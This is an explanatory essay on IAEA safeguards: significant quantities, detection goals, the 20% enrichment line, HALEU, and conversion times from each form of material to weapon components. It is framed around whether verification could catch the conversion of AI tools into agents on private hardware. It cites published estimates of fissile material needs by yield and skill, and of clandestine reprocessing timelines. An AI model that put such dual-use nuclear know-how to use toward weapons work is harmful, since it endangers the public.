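# IAEA timely-detection goals, conversion times for nuclear materials, and whether AI verification could give comparable warning

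## What nuclear safeguards are meant to detect, and the AI question modelled on them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and monitoring, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency has no police and cannot seize anything, but its inspectors can notice that material is missing and tell governments. They plan their work around three estimates: how much material a state would need for one bomb, how long it would take to turn that material into bomb components, and how soon inspectors should notice the loss. Similar questions come up in regulating artificial intelligence (AI), where some proposals would allow one kind of system but forbid another that a user could make from it.

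### Uranium, plutonium and the steps to a weapon

A nuclear explosive needs a material whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a very fast chain reaction, which in practice means uranium or plutonium.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are versions of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238, and only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb depends on. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines enriched uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and enriched uranium with less than 20% as low enriched uranium (LEU), the usual fuel of power reactors. Enrichment plants also leave behind depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

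Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but reactors make it. A uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the used fuel among highly radioactive fission products. Using it in a bomb requires reprocessing, the chemical separation of nuclear material from those products. Thorium yields uranium-233 in much the same way, and uranium-233 can also be used in a weapon.

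The IAEA bases its most important distinction, between direct use and indirect use material, on this chemistry. Direct use material is plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU, which a state can make into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Indirect use material is everything else: LEU, natural and depleted uranium, and thorium. Plutonium in used fuel counts as direct use material, even though no one can build a bomb from a fuel rod, because the plutonium already exists and only needs to be separated. The IAEA puts it in a separate category, irradiated direct use material, because separation takes time and effort.

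Nuclear materials were also a practical basis for an inspection system. The IAEA (1983) pointed out that they are far easier to detect and measure accurately than conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria. In the early years they were also scarce and expensive, and only a few countries had them, so inspectors could hope to account for them.

### One sentence in a model agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. To avoid negotiating each safeguards agreement from scratch, the IAEA drew up a model text, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees it, approved the text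 in April 1971. Agreements based on this model are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. Older agreements covered only particular items, typically a reactor or a load of fuel that a foreign supplier had sold.

Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (corrected version, 1972), defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of ..." from peaceful use to weapons, to other nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Safeguards are also meant to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

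Diversion is the removal of declared material from peaceful use. It may be abrupt, with a state taking enough for a bomb all at once, or protracted, with the state taking small amounts over months. The words "purposes unknown" mean that inspectors do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb, only that material has left peaceful use and the state cannot account for it.

The deterrence half of the sentence depends on how a government would weigh its options. A government that had decided to build a bomb could divert material secretly, set up a hidden fuel cycle, or leave the NPT openly, which takes three months' notice. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA argued that the risk of detection should be high enough to make any other route look better than secret diversion. Open withdrawal, after all, would alert other governments. But the agency conceded that it could adjust only how hard it looked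 for diversion, and could not know how large the risk seemed to the government or what penalties other states would impose if it were caught.

This is why the timing of detection matters as much as detection itself. Even an accurate report would be inadequate if it arrived after the bomb was finished. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, James Larrimore, who worked on safeguards at the IAEA from 1985, says that inspectors' principal goal should be to alert the Board early enough for governments to act.

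Under paragraph 29 of the model agreement, the fundamental measure is material accountancy, which checks the operator's books against independent measurements. Containment and surveillance, mostly seals and cameras, support it. Under paragraph 30, the result is a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the recorded and measured amounts, together with its margin of error. The agreement also requires inspectors to avoid hampering the state's economic development or interfering unduly in the running of its plants, and allows them to request only the minimum information they need.

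INFCIRC/153 does not define its key terms, as Cochran (2005) observes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Two of them, "significant" and "timely", determine how much inspection is required, but an inspector could not learn from the text whether a missing kilogram of plutonium was significant or whether discovering the loss after six months was timely. Because the text obliged inspectors both to inspect and to avoid intruding, they and the operators were bound to disagree about how much inspection was enough until someone supplied figures.

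### SAGSI and the four numbers

That job fell to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of experts that the IAEA's Director General set up in 1975. Its ten original members sat as individuals, not as delegates, though their governments had to consent to the appointments and most came from national safeguards establishments. In the account *SAGSI*, Carlson, a former chairman of the group, lists the interpretation of "timely detection", "significant quantity" and "risk of early detection" among its first tasks.

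SAGSI found four terms in paragraph 28, some stated and some only implied, that needed a number before anyone could plan an inspection. In 1977 it sent its estimates to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards. The four are:

- **Significant quantity (SQ).** The approximate amount of a material with which no one can rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms.
- **Detection time.** The longest that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. SAGSI tied this to conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components for a weapon, which runs from about a week for plutonium metal to about a year for LEU.
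- **Detection probability.** The chance that inspectors discover the diversion if it happens. By 1983 the IAEA was aiming for 90 to 95%.
- **False alarm probability.** The chance that inspectors conclude something is missing when nothing is. The aim was less than 5%.

Because every measurement carries some error, an inspector who raises the alarm at the slightest discrepancy will catch more diversions but also accuse more innocent operators. Better instruments or more samples reduce this trade-off but cost more. According to the IAEA booklet, the 5% false-alarm probability was used only to work out sample sizes, and the real rate of false accusation was far lower because inspectors followed up any anomaly before drawing a conclusion. The 90 to 95% detection probability applied only to accountancy. The agency had no satisfactory way to calculate what cameras and seals added, so it had no overall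 detection probability for any plant that used them alongside accountancy.

The four numbers have less authority than their later use might suggest. SAGSI offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well they had gone, and Cochran stresses that the IAEA accepted them as guidelines, not requirements. In 1983 the agency acknowledged that no one could deduce such values from physical or technical axioms, and that policy had a part in choosing them. It called them detection goals and derived from them a separate set of inspection goals for each plant, which had to be achievable with the available instruments and acceptable to the operator. If an inspectorate falls short of a detection goal, it has missed a planning target, but no one has broken an agreement.

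A declassified American memorandum gives some idea of how rough the process could be. In *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles as Detailed in State Cable* (Shea and Smith, 1978), two directors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained to their commissioners where the US government's proposals had come from. An informal group of officials from several agencies had worked on criteria to advise the American member of SAGSI, and in October 1977 the State Department cabled a set of criteria to its embassies. The cable gave quantities, including the 8 kilograms for plutonium, along with detection times, detection probabilities of 90 to 99% and false alarm rates of 1 to 5%. The figures came mainly from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Shea and Smith reported that the figures were not based on a formal study and that no one had rigorously checked whether they were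 consistent with one another. Officials regarded them as desirable goals and did not think the IAEA could meet them at the time.

The commission's staff attached their objections. They said some combinations of detection and false alarm rates in the cable might be virtually impossible to achieve, and a published threshold might unintentionally suggest that smaller thefts were of no concern. The memorandum does not discredit SAGSI, though. The cable went out almost four weeks after the September meeting its drafters had hoped to influence, and SAGSI may have had better analysis of its own. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the group's reports go only to the Director General and the IAEA's staff, a secrecy that Carlson himself regrets.

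In 1983 the IAEA still expected to replace the provisional values once it had developed better ones, but the quantities in its 2022 glossary are the same. The glossary has no legal status, according to its foreword.

### Material that nobody declared

The discussion so far covers only material that a state has declared. Formally, a comprehensive safeguards agreement goes further. It obliges the state to declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA has the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. For two decades, however, the agency had few means of looking for undeclared material. The 1983 booklet presented this limit as unavoidable, stating that no state would let foreign inspectors search its territory for unreported items. It added that other countries' intelligence services would probably detect a sizable secret plant.

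After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had been running a clandestine weapons programme. Careful accounting at declared sites had not protected against work at undeclared ones. The IAEA's response led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider information and access so that it can look for undeclared activities. States can choose whether to sign it in addition to their comprehensive safeguards agreements.

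For a state with both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state, declared or not, remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. Without the protocol, the agency's yearly finding covers only declared material. Once it has drawn the broader conclusion, the IAEA may inspect some of the state's plants less intensively. Unlike a material balance, the broader conclusion depends on inspectors reviewing everything they know about a country and finding no sign of diversion or hidden work. Carlson acknowledges that a conclusion about the absence of something can never be as definitive as a count of a declared stock.

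### The same question about AI tools and agents

Some proposals for governing AI would permit AI tools and forbid AI agents. An AI tool, such as a program that translates documents, answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals through its own chain of actions. An AI agent plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. An agent told to fix a fault in a company's website, for example, might search the code, write a repair, test it and install it. Both definitions are contested, and so is the boundary between tools and agents.

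A rule that permits AI tools but forbids agents shares a problem with nuclear safeguards, because the permitted thing can be the starting material for the forbidden one. Tool-to-agent conversion means turning a permitted tool into an agent by adding software around it, training it further, or both. This may well happen on private hardware, meaning computers that belong to a company, a state or a person and that no inspector or cloud provider (a firm that rents out computing power) monitors. Such hardware ranges from a single workstation to a hidden data centre. Inspectors would have more time and more evidence to detect a conversion that took a year in a large data centre than one that took an afternoon on a single machine, which might be finished before anyone had a reason to investigate. The case for such a rule therefore depends partly on how quickly a tool can become an agent and on who,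 if anyone, would notice.

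## The significant quantity: how much material counts

Inspectors cannot chase every missing gram, so the IAEA plans its work around the significant quantity (SQ), the rough amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. At each plant, inspectors try to do enough checking to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more during an accounting period, and that the operator did not secretly produce or separate direct use material there. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives these values:

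| Material | One SQ |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

For enriched uranium, the IAEA counts only the uranium-235, so one SQ of HEU is about 27 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment but 125 kg at 20%. For power reactor fuel enriched to 4.5%, one SQ is about 1.7 tonnes. All plutonium counts equally unless at least 80% of it is plutonium-238, an isotope used as a heat source in small electric generators.

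An SQ differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Critical mass varies with the bomb's design, because less metal is needed when explosives compress it to a higher density. The SQ also includes material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose while converting it to metal and shaping the parts.

People often describe the SQ as the amount, or the minimum amount, needed for one bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to both descriptions because the figure is meant for working out what inspections a plant needs and how often. The IAEA has added to the confusion by also calling the values for direct use material "threshold amounts", which it defined as roughly the amount needed for a single nuclear device.

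### Where 8 and 25 kilograms came from

SAGSI, the IAEA's advisory group, recommended the values in 1977, but they are older than the group. The IAEA cited a 1967 United Nations document as its source for the threshold amounts, according to *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995) by Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation that also studied nuclear arsenals. The paper also reprints a 1994 letter in which Bruno Pellaud, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, dated the original analyses to more than 25 years earlier. In a 1992 paper, Thomas Shea, an IAEA official, wrote that the values "relate to the potential acquisition of a first nuclear explosive" by a state that has none.

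A first plutonium bomb does suggest a way to arrive at 8 kg. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had a core of about 6.2 kg. In NRDC's *Technical Realities Confronting Transition to a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, the organisation pointed out that adding 30% for manufacturing losses gives almost exactly the IAEA's figure:

6.2 kg × 1.3 ≈ 8.1 kg

This is a reconstruction by critics, who then argued that the allowance was too generous. It would be like losing a 4-millimetre layer from a core with a radius of 4.5 centimetres, which seemed a lot to lose with computer-controlled machine tools. A bomb-maker could also recover much of the scrap.

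The 25 kg figure for HEU is harder to trace. Cochran infers that the IAEA assumed an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress the core from all sides, as at Nagasaki. The figure cannot come from the Hiroshima bomb, which contained about 64 kg of HEU by his estimate. That bomb used a gun design, which fires one piece of uranium into another and needs a lot of uranium because it barely compresses it. If he is right, the IAEA assumes that a first-time bomb-maker is already fairly capable.

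### The case for much smaller values

In August 1994, Cochran and Paine wrote to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asking for an eightfold cut in the significant quantities, to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg of uranium-235 for HEU. German police had recently seized plutonium and uranium believed to come from Russia, and Cochran and Paine thought the official values made such seizures look less serious than they were.

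Their case rested on estimates of how much material a bomb needs at different explosive yields and levels of technical skill. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of chemical explosive, and the Nagasaki bomb released about 20. The lowest and highest yields in their table come out as follows:

| Yield | Plutonium, low skill | Plutonium, high skill | HEU, low skill | HEU, high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
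| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | 6 kg | 3 kg | 16 kg | 5 kg |

"Skill" here means how strongly a design compresses its core. The low-skill column corresponds to the Nagasaki design, and Cochran and Paine calculated that the same design with half the plutonium would still have produced about a kiloton. They said such an explosion in a city centre would cause severe blast damage across roughly 40 blocks. Past tests also give the smaller figures some support. According to Cochran and Paine, the United States tested bombs of about one kiloton in 1951, one with only 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and another with 5 to 6 kg of HEU. NRDC later added a 1956 British test that produced 3 kilotons from a 2 kg plutonium core.

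How far the estimates in the table fall below the IAEA's SQ depends on the skill and yield assumed. A low-skill bomb of 20 kilotons needs 6 kg of plutonium, or close to 8 kg with an allowance for losses. At one kiloton, the low-skill figure drops to 3 kg, well under half the SQ. Only the most skilled design at the lowest yield needs as little as 1 kg, which justifies the full eightfold cut. So the SQ looks about right for a state that wants to copy the Nagasaki bomb, but too high for one that would accept a lower yield. The IAEA's definition doesn't settle which case should set the SQ, because it gives no minimum yield for a "nuclear explosive device".

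The estimates also have weaknesses. Cochran told the *New York Times* that they came from personal calculations, government documents and conversations with weapons experts who would not be named. He and Paine assigned the skill labels by judgement and assumed that the bomb-maker had already mastered the other difficult parts of the design. The American and British tests are good evidence of what is physically possible, but weaker evidence of what a new team could rely on, because the laboratories behind them had years of experience and could test their designs.

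The IAEA took roughly this view. In a footnote that Cochran and Paine quote, it acknowledged that the "highly sophisticated techniques" of the nuclear-weapon states could reduce the amounts significantly, but set these aside as special cases. Cochran and Paine replied that American designers knew the techniques by the early 1950s and that much of the information had since become public. Safeguards also apply to technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany. I think their argument is strong, because the IAEA plans for a capable opponent elsewhere.

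In its standard inspection criteria, the IAEA assumes that any state might already have the means to turn diverted material into a usable form, whatever inspectors know about that state's industry.

Cochran and Paine also wanted the SQ to be smaller than the amount needed for a weapon. A state could take part of a bomb's worth from each of several plants, and inspectors who looked for a whole bomb's worth at each one might miss it.

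American practice gives them some support. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, and Moore attributes the difference to assumptions about the adversary. The rules for guarding material against theft are stricter still. Cochran and Paine describe a formula that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to decide which sites need the tightest security:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

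The United States gives its tightest protection to quantities starting at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235. The plutonium threshold is a quarter of the amount the IAEA calls significant, but a security threshold is not an estimate of what a bomb contains. A regulator may reasonably want guards in place well before a thief could take that much.

The choice of figure also affects how outsiders estimate the number of bombs other countries have. In 1994 the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, which most people took to be enough for one or two weapons. Cochran and Paine argued that it could be enough for five or more with more advanced designs.

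An across-the-board cut may not be the best correction, though. Moore cites a 2016 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, who compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the current values could leave some materials under-regulated while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. Finer distinctions might help with plutonium, for example. Plutonium from fuel that spends only a short time in a reactor is the kind a bomb-maker would most want, but it receives no stricter safeguards than any other plutonium, according to *Plutonium isotopics non proliferation and safeguards issues*, a paper from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The department saw a good case for changing this. Such plutonium made up a fairly small share of the total under safeguards, so inspecting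 it more closely would not cost much.

### Why the IAEA kept its figures

In 1994, IAEA spokesman David Kyd told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates of the material needed for a bomb, including 8 kg of plutonium, were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, and they set the benchmarks.

In a more guarded letter to Cochran and Paine, Pellaud wrote that the IAEA had reviewed the values repeatedly, weighing the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had never found sufficient reason to change them. He added that detection is a continuum, so inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss of any size. This is a fair point, since inspectors could detect a loss of 7 kg of plutonium even though the SQ is 8 kg. But the chance of detection falls as the missing amount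 shrinks, and safeguards designed to detect a loss of 8 kg with high probability do not guarantee any particular chance of detecting a loss of 2 kg.

Weapons designers disagreed about the proposal. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, accepted that experts could use less material but doubted that terrorist groups could, and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". Ted Taylor, another former Los Alamos designer, praised NRDC for publishing the lower numbers. The physicist Richard Garwin, a long-standing government adviser, took a middle position and suggested cutting the plutonium value to 4 kg or somewhat less.

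Much of the resistance was about money. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium SQ to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, because inspectors have to return before a state could have diverted one SQ. This is only a rough rule, since the IAEA also bases its schedule on how quickly each material could be converted into weapon parts, but Kyd's estimate was similar. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities, and he thought this cost could easily double. Moore describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded, which makes any change to the SQ a political matter among the governments that would have to pay.

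A smaller SQ would also affect plant operators. Cochran and Paine gave the example of a hypothetical factory that makes plutonium fuel, where 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment and the operator can measure it only to within 10%. With an SQ of 8 kg, the uncertainty takes about five years to come close to the SQ (10% of 75 kg is 7.5 kg). With an SQ of 1 kg, it exceeds the SQ in the first year, and the factory has to shut down for cleaning. To Cochran and Paine, this showed how much plutonium a state could hide under the existing rules. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British reprocessing company, saw a "hidden agenda" to close her industry. She said that refitting every plant to measure smaller quantities would be so expensive that nobody would do it, and that no one had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site.

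A state with enough expertise can build a bomb with less than 8 kg of plutonium, though it is less clear how little a beginner could manage with. Calculations about bomb cores can't settle how small a loss the IAEA should look for, because that depends on budgets and consent. Yet the agency uses one number both to estimate what a bomb requires and to set its detection goal. Its definition reads like a physical estimate, but Pellaud's letter shows that cost helped to keep the value where it is. The IAEA could publish a lower technical figure next to the one it can afford to inspect for, although governments would then have to acknowledge the gap. Moore calls the gap an arguable "hole" in the system and wants it recognised and kept under review.

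### The 20% line

The table of SQs has another oddity, which appears when uranium crosses from one category to the next. Cochran's example is 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or, to keep it formally in the LEU category, just under. It contains 75 kg of uranium-235 and so counts as one SQ. Suppose a state enriches it further to 93.5%, leaving behind waste, known as tails, with 0.3% uranium-235. The amount of product follows from the fact that the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out:

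375 kg × (20 − 0.3) ÷ (93.5 − 0.3) ≈ 79 kg

Those 79 kg contain about 74 kg of uranium-235. At 25 kg each, that is almost three SQs of HEU, although the state started with one SQ and added no material.

The mismatch is smaller for less enriched material. Ten tonnes of natural uranium also count as one SQ, but the same formula gives only about 44 kg of product, or between one and two SQs of HEU, because more uranium-235 ends up in the tails. The LEU value is therefore most lenient just below 20% enrichment, where the material is closest to weapons-usable.

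It is closer than the percentages suggest. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and most of that effort goes into the early stages, when there is a great deal of uranium-238 to remove. DFAT's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards* gives figures for a plant that starts with 5,640 kg of natural uranium and ends with 25 kg at 93%:

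| Enrichment | Uranium remaining | Share of the total work done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 703 kg | 64% |
| 19.9% | 118 kg | 90% |
| 93% | 25 kg | 100% |

At 19.9% enrichment, the 118 kg of uranium contain about 23 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of an SQ of LEU. The last tenth of the enrichment work turns this material into nearly a full SQ of HEU.

This matters more now because some companies want to sell fuel in this range. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) contains 10% to 20% uranium-235, compared with less than 5% in the fuel of today's light-water power reactors. Many small modular reactor designs need it, in quantities from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

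Kemp, Lyman, Deinert and colleagues (2024), in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, argued that such fuel could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. In their account, the risk once seemed minor because experts expected plutonium fuel, which would have been far more attractive to a bomb-maker, to become widespread. It did not, and the information and computing tools for weapons design have since spread. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, set out its concerns about the article in an *Open letter to Science* (2024), while agreeing that proliferation risks need continual evaluation.

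Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who co-wrote the article, has since proposed a threshold in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025). He notes that US national laboratories have called the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical but not impossible. A HALEU bomb would need more material and would probably be less efficient, but might still have a significant yield. Lyman concludes that HALEU containing about 20 kg of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kg of fuel at the top of HALEU's enrichment range, deserves the same protection as the most sensitive quantities of HEU and plutonium. Under current rules, no amount of HALEU qualifies for that protection. His figure concerns protection against theft, but if he is right about the physics, an SQ of 75 kg is hard to defend for this material.

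Lyman returned to the subject in *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, November 2025). He drew on a newly released document about the origins of the IAEA's criteria, apparently the memorandum by Shea and Smith, and argued that it strengthened the case for concern about HALEU. The magazine presented his findings as showing that reactors using the fuel urgently need an international review.

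The IAEA could move the 20% line or add a category between LEU and HEU. DFAT considered both options and agreed that a nuclear device is theoretically possible with uranium enriched to as little as 10%, though it would be harder to build and less predictable. But the department warned against a rigid new scheme and preferred to let inspectors account for such differences informally, with published guidelines. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, said her agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies study of HALEU. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reported her saying that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form. The SQ reflects only enrichment and quantity. The IAEA accounts for form separately, when it estimates conversion time.

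## Conversion times: from each form of material to weapon components

Eight kilograms of plutonium make one SQ whether they sit in a vault as metal or lie scattered through used fuel at the bottom of a cooling pond, but a state could make bomb parts from the metal much sooner. The IAEA allows for this difference in its estimates of conversion time, the time needed to make finished metal components. Its 2022 glossary has four:

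| Starting material | Main stages | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 metal | Shaping | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, unirradiated mixtures such as mixed-oxide fuel, and scrap | Conversion to metal, then shaping | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 in irradiated fuel | Reprocessing, conversion to metal, shaping | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment; thorium | Enrichment, or irradiation and reprocessing; then conversion to metal and shaping | 3 to 12 months |

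The glossary lists only the materials and the times, but the stages follow from what a weapon requires. Metal only needs to be shaped into parts, while a compound, such as an oxide powder, must first be converted to metal. Mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel blends plutonium oxide with uranium oxide, so a bomb-maker would also have to separate the two. Scrap must be purified. The IAEA says no single factor determines the range of one to three weeks, but pure compounds tend to fall at the lower end and mixtures and scrap at the higher end.

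Irradiated fuel must be reprocessed before the material in it can be made into weapon components, and workers must handle it from behind heavy shielding. LEU and natural uranium must either be enriched or be irradiated in a reactor and then reprocessed, and only the second route works for thorium.

All four estimates are orders of magnitude, which the IAEA labels "order of days", "order of weeks" and "order of months", so the differences between them do not measure how long each extra stage takes. For example, the lower estimate for a pure compound is one week, no longer than for metal, even though the compound needs an additional step.

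### A state that has prepared everything else

The estimates apply to a state that has already done everything it can without the diverted material. The IAEA assumes that the necessary conversion and manufacturing plants exist and that the state has tested its processes, perhaps by making dummy components from a substitute material. It also assumes that the state has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA added that the diversion would be part of a plan designed to succeed with minimal risk of discovery until the state had finished at least one bomb.

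Conversion time ends when the metal components are ready. It excludes the time needed to transport the material to the conversion plant, assemble the bomb and complete any later step, such as fitting the bomb to a missile.

For these reasons, a conversion time is a lower limit, not a forecast of when a state will get a bomb. A country with plutonium metal but no weapon design or workshop would need much longer than ten days, and even a fully prepared country would need some extra time for transport and assembly. *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, a 1980 article in the agency's bulletin, defined conversion time as the minimum time needed for the work.

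### Why inspectors plan for the worst case

Few states would meet all these conditions, but inspectors have good reasons to plan as if any state might, partly because they would have trouble seeing the preparations. Safeguards track nuclear material, and a rehearsal with a substitute metal doesn't involve any. Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004), in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*, point out that work on weapon design and preparations for making the parts are hard to detect, and that the evidence is often ambiguous even when found. The first clear sign might be missing material, and by then it would be too late to start estimating how well prepared the state was.

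Making the same assumption about every country also spares the IAEA from having to accuse any of them. In a 1985 booklet, the IAEA compared its approach to airport security, where staff check every bag as if it might contain something prohibited, without suspecting any particular passenger. The agency likewise assumed a low but non-zero risk of diversion in every country. If it had instead judged each government's intentions, its inspection schedule would have publicly shown which governments it suspected.

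The two possible errors also have very different consequences. If the IAEA assumes that a state needs three months and the state needs only three weeks, inspectors may return to find the parts already finished. If the IAEA assumes too short a time, it wastes money on extra visits and annoys some plant operators. These drawbacks matter to an agency with a small budget, so the IAEA does not insist on the worst case everywhere. Under the 2001 glossary, it could accept later detection in states with the broader conclusion, since a state without hidden plants would have to build some before it could use diverted material.

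In its worst case, the IAEA assumes that the necessary plants exist but does not specify how large they are or how fast they work. This omission matters a great deal for enriching uranium, but little for shaping a few kilograms of metal.

### Metal and unirradiated compounds

Cochran went through the conversion times one by one in his 2005 paper. Twenty years later, Sokolski (2025), in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, set Cochran's estimates beside the IAEA's and called for an update:

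| Material | IAEA | Cochran's estimate, as given by Sokolski |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 7 to 10 days | 7 to 10 days |
| Fresh MOX | 1 to 3 weeks | 7 to 10 days |
| Spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 months, or 7 to 10 days with a plant ready |
| LEU | 3 to 12 months | Weeks to months |

The critics are connected through the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), so their agreement counts for less than the evidence they cite. Sokolski directs NPEC, a Washington organisation that opposes the spread of some civilian nuclear technology. NPEC also published the report by Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard and co-hosted the conference where Cochran presented his paper.

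The evidence for metal comes from the Hiroshima bomb and supports the IAEA's conversion time. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent the bomb's uranium to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in small batches over about a year. Cochran estimates that Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kg of HEU by 14 July 1945, only 3 kg more than the bomb contained. Allowing for some losses, it had probably not produced enough before that date. The journey to Los Alamos took about two days, and the last six components left Albuquerque by plane on the morning of 26 July. Cochran infers that Los Alamos made the last of them in nine days or less.

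This check is good but imprecise, because the date depends on an estimate of total production. Oak Ridge made about 22 kg in the six weeks from mid-June, or nearly 4 kg a week. If Cochran's total is 4 kg too low, Oak Ridge had enough uranium about a week earlier, and the laboratory could have taken more than two weeks. The nine days also cover only the last few parts, because most of the uranium had arrived long before. On the other hand, the bomb needed more than one SQ of HEU and had several uranium components, while Cochran expects an implosion bomb to need only one or two components. The episode makes an estimate of days more plausible than one of months for uranium, but it does not test the IAEA's figure for plutonium.

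The United States dropped the bomb on 6 August, 23 days after Oak Ridge had probably made enough uranium. Under the IAEA's definition, conversion time would include at most nine of those days. It would exclude the trip to Los Alamos, the two-day flight to the Pacific island of Tinian, and the final assembly.

Cochran is more critical of the estimate for compounds and mixtures. He accepts the lower end of about a week because converting a compound to metal should add little to the time needed for shaping. But he calls the upper end of three weeks "unnecessarily generous" and thinks a small, specially equipped facility could produce enough plutonium metal for several bombs in a few days.

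Cochran's objection is weaker than it looks because his example starts from a pure plutonium compound, which the IAEA already places near the lower end of the range. The three-week figure is mainly for scrap and mixtures, which take more work. Sokolski's table gives 7 to 10 days for fresh MOX, which is harder to accept because it is the same time given for metal and leaves no time to separate the plutonium and convert it. Cochran may still be right that a well-rehearsed team would need less than three weeks, but he gives no historical example like the one he gives for metal. In any case, the IAEA normally inspects these materials once a month, so a state could finish between inspections whether conversion took one week or three.

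### Spent fuel and the reprocessing plant

Cochran accepts a conversion time of one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, but only for a state that does not already run a reprocessing plant. A declared plant routinely turns spent fuel into separated plutonium, and he argues that a state could take some of this plutonium with little chance that inspectors would notice, unless someone informed on it. The state would then start from an unirradiated compound, so it would need one to three weeks.

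This does not make the IAEA's estimate for spent fuel wrong, because the IAEA's shorter estimate applies once a plant has separated the plutonium. But a country with a reprocessing plant has a faster route than starting from spent fuel, so anyone asking how quickly it could act should look at the plant's output.

A state without a declared plant could try to build one in secret. In an August 1977 memorandum, engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory presented a conceptual design for a small, simple plant. They estimated that a country could have it running four to six months after construction began, and that it would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal, a little more than one SQ, about a week after startup.

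Gilinsky and colleagues explain that the memorandum was part of a political argument over commercial reprocessing. Presidents Ford and Carter had turned against it because it gave countries separated plutonium. Supporters replied that a ban would achieve little, since any country with power reactors could quickly build a crude reprocessing plant. Floyd Culler, the laboratory's assistant director and a leading developer of reprocessing technology, assembled the team to prove this was possible. The engineers knew the subject as well as anyone, but their aim was to show that the job was easy.

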